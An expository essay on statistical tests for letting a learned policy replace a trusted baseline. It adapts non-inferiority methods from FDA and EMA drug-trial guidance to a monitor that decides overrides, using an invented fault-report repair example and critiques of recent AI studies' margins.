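# Statistical tests for letting a learned agent replace a trusted baseline policy

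## The decision: when may a learned policy act in place of a trusted one?

A policy is a rule that chooses an action in each situation. Engineers can write one by hand, or a computer can learn one from data. Organisations that already run a policy they trust often acquire a learned one that may be cheaper or more capable, and must decide whether it may act in the trusted policy's place. Nobody yet knows how good the learned policy is. The organisation has a limited number of outcomes to go on, and outcomes vary by chance, so any decision can turn out wrong. A statistical test can put an upper limit on the probability of a wrong decision, but it cannot reduce that probability to zero.

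Medicine and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains policies by reward, both offer suitable tests. When medical researchers cannot ethically give patients a placebo, they compare the new drug with an established one, as the FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) explains. In reinforcement learning, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh set out in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015) to limit the probability that an algorithm returns a policy that performs below a chosen standard.

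### Baseline, challenger and monitor

The trusted policy now in use is the baseline, or incumbent. The learned policy that may replace it is the challenger. A monitor, an oversight layer above both policies, selects which policy's action the system carries out. An override occurs when the system carries out the challenger's action instead of the baseline's.

Control engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) lists its parts: a simple safe controller, a high-performance but unverified controller, and a safety monitor that switches between them. *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents in mission-critical engineering, traces the pattern to work by Sha in 2001 and describes its use in flight control and spacecraft autonomy. The monitor returns control to the verified safe controller when the system nears the edge of its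 safe range. This protects against sudden danger, but a challenger can stay well inside the safe range and still do worse than the baseline on average over thousands of ordinary cases. Checking for this requires data on the average outcome of each policy π, written V(π).

In the invented example used throughout, a company's machines send in fault reports, and repair rules written by its engineers resolve 90% of them. These rules are the baseline. The null policy, a crude default that restarts the machine and closes the report, would resolve 60%. Like a placebo in a drug trial, it shows how much the engineers' rules add, which is 30 percentage points rather than 90. The challenger is a learned model whose resolution rate is unknown. It costs much less per report, or perhaps handles faults that the rules never covered.

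### Three forms of override

The simplest decision is whether to replace the whole policy. Thomas and colleagues use a fifth of the records to find one promising candidate and keep the rest for a single safety test. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns no new policy. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) applies a similar rule to a self-driving system, which adopts the candidate once a high-confidence lower bound on its performance exceeds the estimated performance of the current policy. The rule's weakness is that it accounts for uncertainty in the candidate's estimated performance but not in the current policy's.

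The challenger can also act in only some states, leaving the rest to the baseline. In *Policy Learning with Abstention*, Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2025) let the learned policy abstain where evidence is limited, and the baseline then acts. For longer sequences of decisions, *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) describes a rule under which the new policy keeps the baseline's probability of taking an action in a given state if the records contain too few examples of that action there.

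Mixing is the remaining form. In every state the system takes the challenger's action with some weight w and the baseline's otherwise:

π_mix(a|s) = w · π_challenger(a|s) + (1 − w) · π_baseline(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that policy π takes action a in state s. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) describes a procedure that tries the weights 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and returns the mixture with the highest lower bound on its estimated performance. If one action settles each fault report, and the challenger resolves 80% of reports and the baseline 90%, a weight of 0.1 on the challenger gives 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 90 = 89%, a loss of one percentage point instead of ten. When actions follow one another, the loss can be larger, because one bad action can worsen the situation for later ones.

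Each form of override produces a new policy, even if most of its actions are still the baseline's. The monitor can therefore always compare the new policy's average outcome with V(baseline). From here on, "the challenger" means whichever policy would result from the override.

### What a test does

Suppose the monitor sends incoming reports at random to the baseline or the challenger and counts how many each resolves. The goal is to estimate D = V(challenger) − V(baseline), in percentage points. The observed difference will differ somewhat from D, and this error is typically larger when there are fewer reports.

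A hypothesis test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim about the true D that the tester wants to disprove. The p-value is the probability of seeing data at least as unfavourable to that claim as the actual data, if the claim were true. If the null hypothesis covers a range of values, the p-value is the largest such probability. The tester rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is no greater than a threshold α chosen in advance, often 0.05 or 0.025. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a type I error, which has probability at most α, and failing to reject a false one is a type II error. Power is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when a particular alternative is true, and it grows with the amount of data. Hemerik (2026) insists in *Multiple Testing* that a tester who does not reject the null hypothesis has made no claim, and in particular has not shown that it is true.

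A confidence interval packs many tests into one range. It contains every value of D that the test would not reject, and in the long run 95% of such 95% intervals contain the true value. For two resolution rates p_b and p_c, each measured on n reports, a good approximation in large samples is

(p_c − p_b) ± 1.96 × √[ p_b(1 − p_b)/n + p_c(1 − p_c)/n ]

### Why "no significant difference" is no evidence of safety

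A nonsignificant difference between the challenger and the baseline is not enough to justify replacing the baseline with the challenger. The usual test has "there is no difference" as its null hypothesis, and a p-value above 0.05 means only that the test did not reject it.

Suppose the challenger's true rate is 80%, so that it fails on twice as many reports as the baseline. With 50 reports for each policy, the power to detect this is only about 29%, so the test ends in "no significant difference" the other 71% of the time. The challenger is equally bad whatever the sample size, but the chance of this result is about 86% with 20 reports each, 19% with 200, and under 1% with 500. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* makes the same point about patients: cutting the number of participants makes an insignificant result much more likely without making the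 groups more alike. For a monitor this creates a bad incentive, because anyone who wants the challenger approved does best by collecting little data, or noisy data.

The mistake is common even among people trained in statistics. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, give the example of a comparison of heart rates in two small groups of subjects, with p = 0.28. If differences of up to 3 beats per minute are too small to matter, the data are inconclusive, because they cannot rule out a larger difference. It would be a mistake to write that heart rate did not differ. According to a University of Oxford announcement of the paper, about half of research papers and conference presentations make this mistake, though the announcement gives no source for the figure.

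### One interval, three null hypotheses

The remedy is to choose a null hypothesis whose rejection would actually justify the override. Three candidates matter here:

- No difference: D = 0. The monitor rejects this if the interval excludes zero on either side.
- Challenger not better: D ≤ 0. The monitor rejects this if the whole interval lies above zero. This is a superiority test.
- Challenger worse by at least M: D ≤ −M. The monitor rejects this if the whole interval lies above −M. This is a non-inferiority test, and M, the non-inferiority margin, is the largest loss that the monitor will tolerate, fixed before anyone sees the data.

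The table applies all three null hypotheses to some possible results. The baseline is at 90% in each, and M is set to 5 points as a placeholder.

| Reports per policy | Challenger resolves | 95% interval for D | "No difference" | "Not better" | "Worse by 5 or more" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 86% | −16.7 to +8.7 | keep | keep | keep |
| 1,000 | 89% | −3.7 to +1.7 | keep | keep | reject |
| 10,000 | 88% | −2.9 to −1.1 | reject (worse) | keep | reject |
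| 2,000 | 93% | +1.3 to +4.7 | reject (better) | reject | reject |
| 1,000 | 80% | −13.1 to −6.9 | reject (worse) | keep | keep |

The results with 50 reports and with 89% resolved would both be reported as "no significant difference". Only the larger test gives the monitor a reason to act, because it rules out a loss of 5 points, while the smaller test does not rule out a loss of more than 16 points.

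The non-inferiority test also puts the burden of proof on the challenger. With 50 reports for each policy, a monitor that treats "no significant difference" as a pass admits the earlier challenger, whose true rate is 80%, about 71% of the time. A monitor that must first reject the hypothesis "worse by 5 percentage points or more" admits it less than 1% of the time. However, the stricter test also turns away most good challengers when data are scarce. A challenger that truly matches the baseline would pass only about 13% of the time with 50 reports each, compared with 96% with 1,000 each. Noise therefore mostly keeps the baseline in place, which gives the people who want the override a reason to gather more data.

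The result with 10,000 reports looks paradoxical. The challenger is demonstrably worse than the baseline and demonstrably non-inferior to it. Schumi and Wittes (2011), in *Through the looking glass*, point out that both can hold at once, since "non-inferior" only means "not unacceptably worse". The FDA gives a related warning about drugs: a non-inferiority trial of this kind aims to show that the new drug works, and a drug can pass without being nearly as effective as the old one. (Readers who consult the FDA's guidance will find the subtraction reversed, control minus test, so that there the upper end of the interval has to stay below M.)

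Drug trials usually use a two-sided 95% interval. Only its lower end counts for approval, so the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025 consultation draft) gives the type I error as 2.5%. In the running example, a challenger whose true rate is exactly 85% would be approved at most about one time in forty, and a worse one less often.

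Reinforcement learning researchers have used both standards. Sawarni and colleagues accept a new policy only if a lower bound on its improvement over the baseline is above zero, which amounts to rejecting the hypothesis that it is no better. The guarantee in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* allows the new policy to fall short of the baseline by a small amount, ζ, which works much like a margin.

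A monitor can also use one interval to test for both non-inferiority and superiority. Schumi and Wittes note that testing for non-inferiority first and superiority second carries no statistical penalty. The European Medicines Agency still wants both aims written down beforehand. It rarely accepts a switch from superiority to non-inferiority once a trial has begun, because someone whose superiority test has failed can always choose a margin wide enough to pass.

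### When "not much worse" is enough

A small loss in performance may be acceptable if the learned policy has other advantages. Schumi and Wittes make this point about medicine, where a slightly weaker drug may have fewer side effects or be easier to take. They imagine a treatment to prevent tuberculosis that gives up a little benefit for a simpler dosing schedule. Similarly, a monitor might accept a challenger that resolves 88% of reports at a tenth of the cost, or in seconds instead of hours. Two more failures per hundred reports than the trusted policy may be acceptable if a failure means a second visit from a technician, but probably not if it means an injury.

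Under the European draft, which was written for drugs, a modest loss can be acceptable when the new product has demonstrated a meaningful advantage elsewhere, but an advantage the sponsor only assumes does not justify a wider margin. This condition seems worth applying to policies too. For the fault-report system, a measured saving per report would count as an advantage, but the belief that the learned model will handle rare faults better would need its own test.

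Sometimes a challenger should have to be shown to be better than the trusted policy, not just about as good. The clearest case is a challenger that costs the same and runs at the same speed, because it offers nothing to make up for a lower score. Superiority is also the safer requirement when the monitor doubts that the comparison could have exposed a bad challenger. Sloppy measurement tends to make two policies look alike, which helps a challenger pass a non-inferiority test but does not help it look superior. For drug trials with this problem, the European Medicines Agency says that a superiority trial may be the only feasible option if a placebo group cannot be used. Repeated replacement is another reason to require superiority. In *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability*, each policy that the system adopts becomes the standard for the next candidate, so small tolerated losses could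 add up.

Demanding superiority requires a lot of data, though. Suppose the challenger truly resolves 91% of reports, one point more than the baseline. The monitor would need roughly 13,500 reports for each policy to have an 80% chance of showing that the challenger is better. It would need only about 375 for each to have the same chance of showing that the challenger is not worse by 5 points or more.

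## How much worse may the challenger be? Setting the margin

The margin of 5 percentage points has been a placeholder so far, but the choice of margin determines which challengers pass. With enough data, a monitor would approve a challenger that resolves 80% of fault reports if the margin were 12 points, and would reject one that resolves 88% if the margin were 1 point. Whoever sets the margin has to justify it before the test begins. Drug regulators do this with two limits, one based on evidence and one on judgement.

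### The whole advantage and the largest acceptable loss

The FDA calls these limits M1 and M2. M1 is the entire advantage over placebo that the trial's designers can assume the established drug still has in the new trial. M2 is the largest loss against the established drug that doctors would accept. M2 can never exceed M1. If the established drug cures 10 more patients per hundred than placebo, a new drug that cures 12 fewer than the established one is worse than placebo, even if doctors would tolerate a loss of 12.

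A non-inferiority trial usually has no placebo group, so its designers estimate M1 from older trials. They normally use the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the established drug's advantage, because the average could be too high by chance. Overestimating M1 is dangerous because a trial could then rule out a loss of M1 for a drug that has no effect. In a draft guideline whose consultation closed on 31 May 2026, the European Medicines Agency also caps the margin at M1 and usually expects sponsors to set it lower.

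The FDA illustrates the steps with reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. The established drug was streptokinase. Pooled placebo-controlled trials showed that streptokinase lowered mortality by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower bound of 2.1, so M1 was 2.1. The next step was a clinical decision that a new drug had to keep at least half of this benefit, which made M2 1.05 points. In the worst case, this tolerated about ten extra deaths per thousand patients. A trial called INJECT compared the two drugs and ruled out an increase of 1.05 points, and reteplase went on the market. (The trial used a one-sided 95% interval, so its type I error was 5% rather than the more usual 2.5%.)

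The streptokinase example also shows a weakness of margins in percentage points. Mortality among placebo patients was falling as other care improved. A drug that prevents a fixed share of deaths saves fewer lives when fewer patients would have died without it, so an M1 of 2.1 points would in time have exceeded the drug's real benefit. Later trials of clot-dissolving drugs therefore used ratios. Tenecteplase was compared with the established drug, alteplase, which cut mortality to at most 0.78 times the placebo rate. To keep half of that benefit, tenecteplase could have a mortality rate of at most 0.89 times the placebo rate, so the margin was 0.89/0.78 = 1.14. The trial's upper limit was 1.104, which was below the margin, so the drug passed.

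Ximelagatran, a blood thinner, did not. Its trial compared it with warfarin in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. The FDA's worked example pools six placebo-controlled trials of warfarin, published between 1989 and 1993. Patients on warfarin had strokes and similar events at 0.361 times the placebo rate, with an interval from 0.248 to 0.527. At the cautious end of that interval, going without warfarin multiplies the rate by 1/0.527 = 1.898, which is M1. M2 again preserves half of the effect. Halving an effect on a ratio scale means halving its logarithm, which is the same as taking the square root, so M2 is √1.898 = 1.378.

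In the trial, the event rate on ximelagatran was 1.39 times the rate on warfarin, with an interval from 0.91 to 2.12. The interval contains 1, so a test of "no difference" would not have been significant. But it also extends beyond 1.378 and even 1.898, so the trial could not rule out that ximelagatran had lost all of warfarin's benefit.

### Fixed margin or synthesis

These examples all use the fixed-margin method, in which the designers reduce the old data to a single number before the new trial starts. The alternative, the synthesis method, has no such number. It combines the old and new data in one estimate of how the new option compares with placebo. In the terms of policies:

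V(challenger) − V(null) = [V(challenger) − V(baseline)] + [V(baseline) − V(null)]

The new comparison gives the first bracket and the old data give the second. Both methods use this sum and need the constancy assumption, which is that the baseline's advantage measured in the past still holds.

They differ in how they treat chance errors. A standard error is the typical size of such an error, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. Let D̂ be the observed difference between challenger and baseline, with standard error SE_N, and let A be the baseline's past advantage over the null policy, with standard error SE_H. The fixed-margin method with M = M1 requires

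D̂ − 1.96 × SE_N > −(A − 1.96 × SE_H)

Moving everything to one side, as the European Medicines Agency does in an annex, gives

D̂ + A − 1.96 × (SE_N + SE_H) > 0

The synthesis method requires instead

D̂ + A − 1.96 × √(SE_N² + SE_H²) > 0

The square root of the summed squared standard errors is the correct standard error for a sum of two independent estimates, because their errors partly cancel. The fixed-margin method is stricter because it takes the pessimistic end of both intervals at once, as if both errors were always unfavorable. If the two standard errors are equal, their sum is 1.41 times the root. Provided constancy holds, an option no better than placebo then passes only about 0.3% of the time instead of 2.5%.

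The FDA regards the extra strictness as an allowance for small departures from constancy. The European Medicines Agency trusts it less, because the size of the allowance depends on SE_N, whose exact value is unknown when the trial is planned. The agency therefore usually also wants the new drug to preserve a stated fraction q of the established drug's effect. To apply this requirement, the fixed-margin method sets the margin to (1 − q) times the lower bound of A, and the synthesis method multiplies both A and SE_H by (1 − q).

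For ximelagatran, the FDA ran both tests with q at one half. A pass required a statistic below −1.96. The synthesis method gave −0.789 and the fixed-margin method −0.618, so the drug failed either way. (The calculation uses a standard error of 0.154 for warfarin's effect on the log scale, while the published interval implies about 0.19. The larger value would have moved both statistics slightly closer to zero.)

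The two methods can also disagree. Suppose the engineers' repair rules once beat the null policy by 30 points, with a lower bound of 24, and the monitor wants the challenger to preserve 80% of that advantage. In a new comparison with 1,000 reports each, the baseline resolves 90% and the challenger 87.5%. The fixed margin is 20% of 24, or 4.8 points. The lower end of the interval for D is −5.3, which is below −4.8, so the challenger fails. The synthesis method starts from 20% of 30, or 6 points. Adding the observed difference of −2.5 leaves 3.5, with a standard error of 1.54. The lower end of that interval is about 0.5, which is above zero, so the challenger passes.

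For an override, the fixed margin seems the better choice. The people affected can discuss a limit of "at most 5 more failures per hundred reports" in advance, but would find it much harder to judge "at least 80% of an advantage that we know only roughly". The European Medicines Agency similarly says that a margin justified by how much loss is acceptable for patients is compatible only with the fixed-margin method. The FDA is more permissive. It generally wants the fixed-margin method for ruling out a loss of M1, but accepts the synthesis method for M2.

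### Is it enough to beat placebo?

The European Federation of Statisticians in the Pharmaceutical Industry (EFSPI) objected to both limits when the FDA published its first draft in 2010. EFSPI's *Comments on Draft FDA "Guidance for Industry"* called M1 a nuisance parameter, a quantity that the calculation needs but that is of no interest in itself. EFSPI argued that the test should address whether the drug works, so the null hypothesis should be that it has no effect, and the type I error should be the chance of declaring an ineffective drug effective. The FDA's draft attached the error rate to a loss of M1 instead. EFSPI also considered the fixed-margin method overly conservative and recommended the synthesis method. It asked why the FDA rejected the synthesis method for M1 if it was valid for M2.

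The European Medicines Agency now concedes part of this. It explains in a draft that the fixed-margin method controls the type I error rate for the chosen margin, but that this is not the error rate of the indirect conclusion that the new drug beats placebo.

EFSPI argued that the FDA's use of M2 was a double standard. A drug tested against placebo only has to beat placebo, while a drug tested against an established drug has to show indirectly that it beats placebo and also preserve a share of the established drug's effect. EFSPI reasoned that if preserving the effect matters, it should matter whenever an effective treatment exists, whatever the trial's design. It wanted a pass on M1 to be enough.

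The FDA kept M2 in its final guidance. Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes* reported that the definition had not changed, although the industry had called it vague and subjective. The FDA argues that if it would be unethical to deny trial patients the established drug's benefit, a new drug should not lose most of that benefit either. The agency is flexible about M2, though. It may accept a trial that was supposed to rule out a loss of 50% of the effect but ruled out only a loss of 52%. It would rarely accept a trial that failed to rule out a loss as large as M1.

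EFSPI's case against M2 is reasonable for licensing drugs but not for overrides. Doctors can keep prescribing an old drug after a new one is licensed, whereas an override replaces the baseline's action. A challenger that resolves 70% of fault reports would beat the null policy by 10 points and still triple the baseline's failures. The monitor needs M2 to reject such a challenger. EFSPI's view of M1 does apply to overrides, since M1 matters to the monitor only as a ceiling on M2.

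### A margin for the fault reports

Neither agency wrote its rules for software policies, so applying them to the fault-report system is an analogy. If the company compared the baseline and the null policy earlier on about 350 reports each, the interval for the baseline's 30-point advantage runs from 24 to 36 points, and M1 is the lower end, 24.

The usual rule of preserving half the effect would give an M2 of 12, allowing 22 failures per hundred reports instead of 10. The European Medicines Agency warns against this reasoning, because a large benefit over placebo does not make a large loss acceptable. It asks sponsors to relate the margin to outcomes that matter to patients, and to consult experts or patient representatives if the evidence is limited. The FDA describes the one-half rule as a custom in heart-disease trials, where effects are small and a stricter margin would usually make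 the trial too large to run. In antibiotic trials, where effects are large, margins of 10 to 15 percentage points are common.

The cost of a failure is a better starting point for the company. Suppose each unresolved report leads to a $40 technician's visit, and the learned model saves $2 per report. A loss of 5 points would add 0.05 × $40 = $2 per report in visits, which cancels the saving. The company could therefore accept a loss of at most 5 points on financial grounds, and it would want a smaller margin if it hoped to profit from the change. An M2 of 5 preserves 19 of the 24 points in M1, or 79%. This margin applies to only one replacement, so a series of replacements would not be covered.

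The company also has to decide whether to state the margin in points or as a ratio. Suppose newer machines have easier faults, so that a restart resolves 80% of reports. If the engineers' rules still fail on a quarter of the reports that a restart fails on, they now resolve 95%, and their advantage over a restart shrinks from 30 points to 15. The old M1 of 24 points is then far too high. A margin of 5 points is still below the new advantage, but it would let failures double, from 5 per hundred reports to 10. A ratio that lets the challenger fail up to 1.5 times as often as the baseline would tighten the margin from 5 points to 2.5. The choice depends on the reason for the margin. A visit costs $40 whatever the failure rate, so the financial argument still supports 5 points. If the company has promised customers that service will not get much worse, the ratio fits better.

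### How many reports a margin requires

A strict margin is expensive to test, and the cost follows from the test itself. The monitor approves the challenger if D̂ is greater than −M + 1.96 × SE, where SE is the standard error of the new comparison. Suppose the challenger is exactly as good as the baseline. D̂ then varies around zero, and 80% of the time it is greater than −0.84 × SE. For a power of 80%, the threshold for approval must therefore equal −0.84 × SE:

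−M + 1.96 × SE = −0.84 × SE, so M = 2.80 × SE

If both policies resolve a share p of the reports and each handles n of them, SE is √[2p(1 − p)/n]. Solving for n gives

n = 2p(1 − p) × 2.80² / M²

With p = 0.9 and a margin of 0.05, each policy needs about 565 reports. Reducing the margin to 0.02 raises that to about 3,530, because the number of reports needed is inversely proportional to the square of the margin.

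These figures assume the two policies are equally good. If the challenger's true difference from the baseline is D, then M + D replaces M in the formula, and p_b(1 − p_b) + p_c(1 − p_c) replaces 2p(1 − p). The table shows how many reports each policy needs when the baseline resolves 90%.

| Margin | Challenger truly resolves 89% | 90% | 91% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 points | 120 | 100 | 80 |
| 5 points | 920 | 565 | 375 |
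| 2 points | 14,750 | 3,530 | 1,500 |

A challenger that is one point worse than the baseline is acceptable under a 2-point margin, but the monitor would need almost 15,000 reports per policy to have a good chance of showing that it is. A wider margin would require fewer reports, but the European Medicines Agency rejects choosing an arbitrary margin to suit the size of a trial. If a trial of feasible size cannot rule out a relevant loss, the agency says the sponsor should acknowledge that the claim cannot be demonstrated to the expected standard.

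### Margins in AI research

AI researchers have started to use non-inferiority tests, and some of them base the margin on random variation in scores. Hou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Operon-S1*, tested whether a small, fast model could take over routine judgements from an AI agent that does biomedical research, hoping to lower costs without losing accuracy. They scheduled five rounds of the original agent, which was the baseline, on each benchmark to learn how much its score varies between rounds, and used that variation to set the margin.

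On BixBench-Verified-50, a set of 50 data-analysis tasks, the margin was 2.8 percentage points. A control that recorded the agent's decisions but never intervened scored 3.0 points below the baseline, with an interval from −9.2 to +2.3. The lower end is well below −2.8, so 50 tasks were too few to show that even a control designed to leave the agent's behaviour unchanged was within the margin.

On SeqQA, which has 600 questions, the margin was only 0.23 points, or fewer than two questions, because two baseline rounds happened to agree closely, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. A standard deviation estimated from two rounds is very unreliable. If scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the true value runs from less than half the estimate to about 32 times it. Another benchmark had only one baseline round, so it had no margin. None of the controllers met the study's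 main hypothesis, which also required efficiency gains on at least four of five benchmarks.

Chen and Pan (2026) came closer to the medical method in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*. They used rewards to train image generators. In the comparison condition, an external judge scored every image produced in training, while their own method used external scores for only one image in 16 or one in 32. They set the margin at half of the comparison condition's advantage over training without external scores, with a minimum of two standard errors of the starting model's score to allow for noise. Half the advantage exceeded this minimum in every case. On the DPG-Bench benchmark, the margins were 2.25 points for one generator and 1.9 for the other.

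Their null policy, training without external scores, made these margins too wide because it left both generators worse than no training did. Full external judging raised DPG-Bench scores above those of the starting models by only 2.1 points for one generator (from 76.9 to 79.0) and 0.9 for the other (from 85.0 to 85.9). Both gains are smaller than the margins, so M2 was larger than M1 with the starting model as the null policy. A method could therefore have lost the entire gain from full external judging and still counted as non-inferior on this benchmark.

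The margins also equal half the differences between scores reported in the paper, so they depended on results from the same study. Chen and Pan's main finding still holds because it is a superiority result, which needs no margin. Their full method with one image in 16 scored significantly higher than the comparison condition on both benchmarks and both generators. The problems with the margins affect the weaker variants, for which Chen and Pan claim only non-inferiority.

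*Stateful CARS*, another paper from 2026, set a margin of 0.10 in advance but had only 15 tasks, too few to test it. By the formula above, two policies with success rates near 90% would need about 140 cases each to rule out a 10-point loss.

### Can noise justify a wider margin?

A margin that grows with the standard error of the comparison makes the test easier to pass with less data, as does requiring only "no significant difference". With a margin of two standard errors, the challenger passes practically whenever it did at least as well as the baseline in the sample, because the lower end of the interval is only 1.96 standard errors below D̂. A challenger that truly resolves 80% of reports, against the baseline's 90%, would pass about 25% of the time with 20 reports per policy, 10% with 50 and 0.3% with 200. With a fixed margin of 5 percentage points, it would pass less than 1% of the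 time at any of these sizes.

A more plausible proposal is to base the margin on the baseline's own variation from one run to the next, as Hou and colleagues did. This variation does not disappear as the number of runs grows. But a steady loss accumulates, while swings in both directions average out over time. If the baseline's resolution rate varies between 87% and 93% from week to week, it still resolves about 9,000 of 10,000 reports. A challenger that averages 87% leaves another 300 machines broken, though users accustomed to swings of 3 points might not notice the loss in a particular week.

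The medical method treats noise in the opposite way. Noisier old trials widen the interval for the established drug's advantage, which lowers M1 and makes the margin stricter. Noise in the new comparison changes how many cases are needed, but not how much loss is acceptable. A monitor can use run-to-run variation to plan the size of a test or to make a margin smaller. Making the margin larger requires evidence that the extra loss would be tolerable, which a measurement of noise cannot provide.

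### Rare, severe harm

A margin on the average outcome gives almost no protection against rare disasters. Suppose one in 500 of the challenger's repairs wrecks the machine. This lowers the resolution rate by at most 0.2 points, far less than any margin discussed so far. The company could price the damage and include it in the average, but then saving $2 on each of 10,000 reports would offset wrecking a $20,000 machine. That trade may be fair for machines, but few people would accept it for injuries.

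Severe harm therefore needs to be measured as a separate endpoint, with its own margin. The European Medicines Agency treats non-inferior safety as a distinct objective, with a margin that reflects an acceptable increase in risk. The FDA's guidance does not cover safety comparisons, but it calls for a stricter M2 when a treatment failure is irreversible.

Often the test will produce no severe events at all, and the question is then how much risk could remain. If each run causes severe harm with probability r, independently of the others, the probability of n runs without harm is (1 − r)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of r at which this probability falls to 5%:

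(1 − r)^n = 0.05

For small r, (1 − r)^n is close to e^(−rn). Taking logarithms gives rn ≈ 3.0, so the upper bound is about 3/n. Hou and colleagues report a case that fits the rule. They recomputed 200 of their generated training tasks, found no errors and gave a one-sided upper bound of 1.5%, which is 3/200. (With 97.5% confidence, the 3 becomes 3.7.)

The 565 reports that were enough for a 5-point margin are far too few here. If the challenger wrecks no machines in 565 reports, the upper bound on its accident rate is 0.53%, or about one in 190. For a company with 100,000 reports a year, that could still mean as many as 530 wrecked machines. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 reports without an accident, or about 47,000 with one. Even a safe challenger, with a true rate of one in 100,000, has a 26% chance of at least one accident in 30,000 reports.

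A direct comparison with the baseline takes even more data. If both policies wreck one machine in 10,000, ruling out one additional wreck per 10,000 reports takes about 157,000 reports for each policy, by the sample-size formula. Setting an upper limit on the challenger's own rate takes less data, and it also limits the increase over the baseline, because the baseline's rate cannot be less than zero.

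The challenger should have to pass on both endpoints, the average outcome and severe harm, just as Chen and Pan required a pass on both of their benchmarks. Requiring both does not raise the type I error rate, because a challenger that is unacceptable on one endpoint still has to pass the test for that endpoint. However, it makes a good challenger less likely to be approved. If a good challenger has an 80% chance of passing each test and the results are independent, it has a 64% chance of passing both.

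The 3/n rule also assumes that the test runs resemble the cases the challenger will handle later. Thirty thousand routine reports are weak evidence about a fault that occurs once a year. When the company cannot collect enough relevant cases, it can keep the baseline for every fault where a wrong repair could wreck a machine and consider the challenger only for the rest.

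## Could the comparison have exposed a bad challenger? Assay sensitivity

A well-chosen margin is of little use if the comparison cannot detect a loss of that size. Suppose a software bug scrambles the company's records, so that a random half of all fault reports is recorded under each policy, whichever policy handled them. Both policies will appear about equally good, however bad the challenger is. With 1,000 reports recorded under each, a challenger that resolves no reports would pass a non-inferiority test with a 5-point margin about 61% of the time, but a superiority test only about 2.5% of the time.

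Schumi and Wittes describe a drug trial with the same fault and write that non-inferiority trials "tend to reward the careless". Mistakes that make two treatments look alike help the new one pass such a trial, but they make a superiority trial harder to pass, so whoever wants the treatment approved has a reason to be careful there.

Some mistakes only add random variation. E10, a guideline on control groups that the FDA issued with other regulators, points out that these mistakes widen the confidence interval and make non-inferiority harder to show. The dangerous mistakes are those that shrink the measured difference between the two policies. More data does not help, because the interval then narrows around the wrong value.

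A comparison has assay sensitivity if it could have revealed a difference of a given size. The FDA applies the term to the difference between the established drug and placebo. A trial has assay sensitivity in this sense if the established drug would have beaten a placebo group by at least M1, had the trial included one. For a monitor, the comparison must also be able to reveal a difference as small as the margin. For the fault reports, M1 is 24 points and the margin is 5, and a comparison that can reveal a 24-point difference can still miss a 5-point one.

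### Past evidence, constancy and quality

Without a placebo group, nobody can observe whether the established drug worked in the new trial. The FDA relies instead on earlier trials in which the drug regularly beat placebo, the close similarity between those trials and the new one, and the good quality of the new trial.

Depression trials often lack the past evidence. *Effectiveness of antidepressants* describes an analysis of 74 trials of 12 drugs that the FDA approved between 1987 and 2004. The agency judged only 38 of the trials positive. *A Systematic Review of Comparative Efficacy of Treatments and Controls for Depression* likewise reports that about half of trials fail to separate active treatments from controls. The E10 guideline does not conclude that the drugs are useless, since many good trials have shown an effect. But patients on placebo often improve substantially and by varying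 amounts, while the effects of the drugs are small or variable. Researchers therefore cannot name a minimum advantage over placebo that an antidepressant will have in the next trial. If the antidepressant has no advantage in that trial, a new drug that does nothing will look just as good.

Small samples probably explain some of the failures, but a small trial would rarely pass a non-inferiority test. The greater danger is a large trial in which the established drug barely works. Such trials also occur outside depression. The FDA mentions that the largest placebo-controlled trial of aspirin after a heart attack found no effect, although the other trials all favoured aspirin.

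In the running example, the company has compared the engineers' repair rules with a restart only once, on about 350 reports each. The FDA warns that a single trial cannot show how much an effect varies from trial to trial, and suggests a 99% interval as one possible precaution. Using that interval would lower M1 from 24 points to 22, still well above a 5-point margin, but the company would not know whether the rules have the same advantage at a new site. Repeating the comparison in several different months and on several types of machine would be better evidence.

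The constancy assumption is more plausible when the old and new trials are similar. The FDA's example is ACE inhibitors, a class of drugs that repeatedly lowered mortality from heart failure when doctors added them to the treatments of the time. Other drugs have since become standard, and nobody knows whether ACE inhibitors still have the same effect when added to those. Software can lose its advantage in the same way, as the engineers' rules did in the earlier example when newer machines had easier faults. The European Medicines Agency wants a stricter margin if a trial's designers expect such a change but still consider the trial acceptable.

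Poor trial quality can undo both of the other supports. The FDA's examples include loose entry criteria, patients who do not follow their treatment, other drugs with overlapping effects, poor measurement and high dropout. E10 adds that assessors who know every patient is receiving a real drug may tend to read blood pressure as normal. People who grade repairs could be similarly generous if they know both policies are serious candidates. The FDA says researchers usually cannot adjust for poor quality afterwards.

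### When the baseline handles the challenger's cases

Mo, Lim and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical considerations in the design and analysis of non-inferiority trials*, simulated the effect of a common fault, patients switching to the other treatment. Each trial had 505 patients per group, a failure rate of about 40% and a margin of 10 points. The new treatment was exactly 10 points worse, so it should have passed 2.5% of the time. When 10% of each group switched, it passed as much as 10% of the time. Their companion article, *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* (2020), gives the range as 8–10%.

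The reason is simple arithmetic. If a share c of each group switches at random, the observed difference is

(1 − 2c) × D

With c = 0.1, a loss of 10 points looks like a loss of 8, which is inside the margin. The normal approximation used so far gives a pass rate of about 9% with 505 patients per group and about 52% with 5,000. With a large enough trial, the inferior treatment would almost always pass.

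Switching is common. Mo and colleagues reviewed 100 non-inferiority trials from five leading medical journals. Of the 95 that reported how patients departed from their assigned treatment, 55 had patients who crossed over to the other group.

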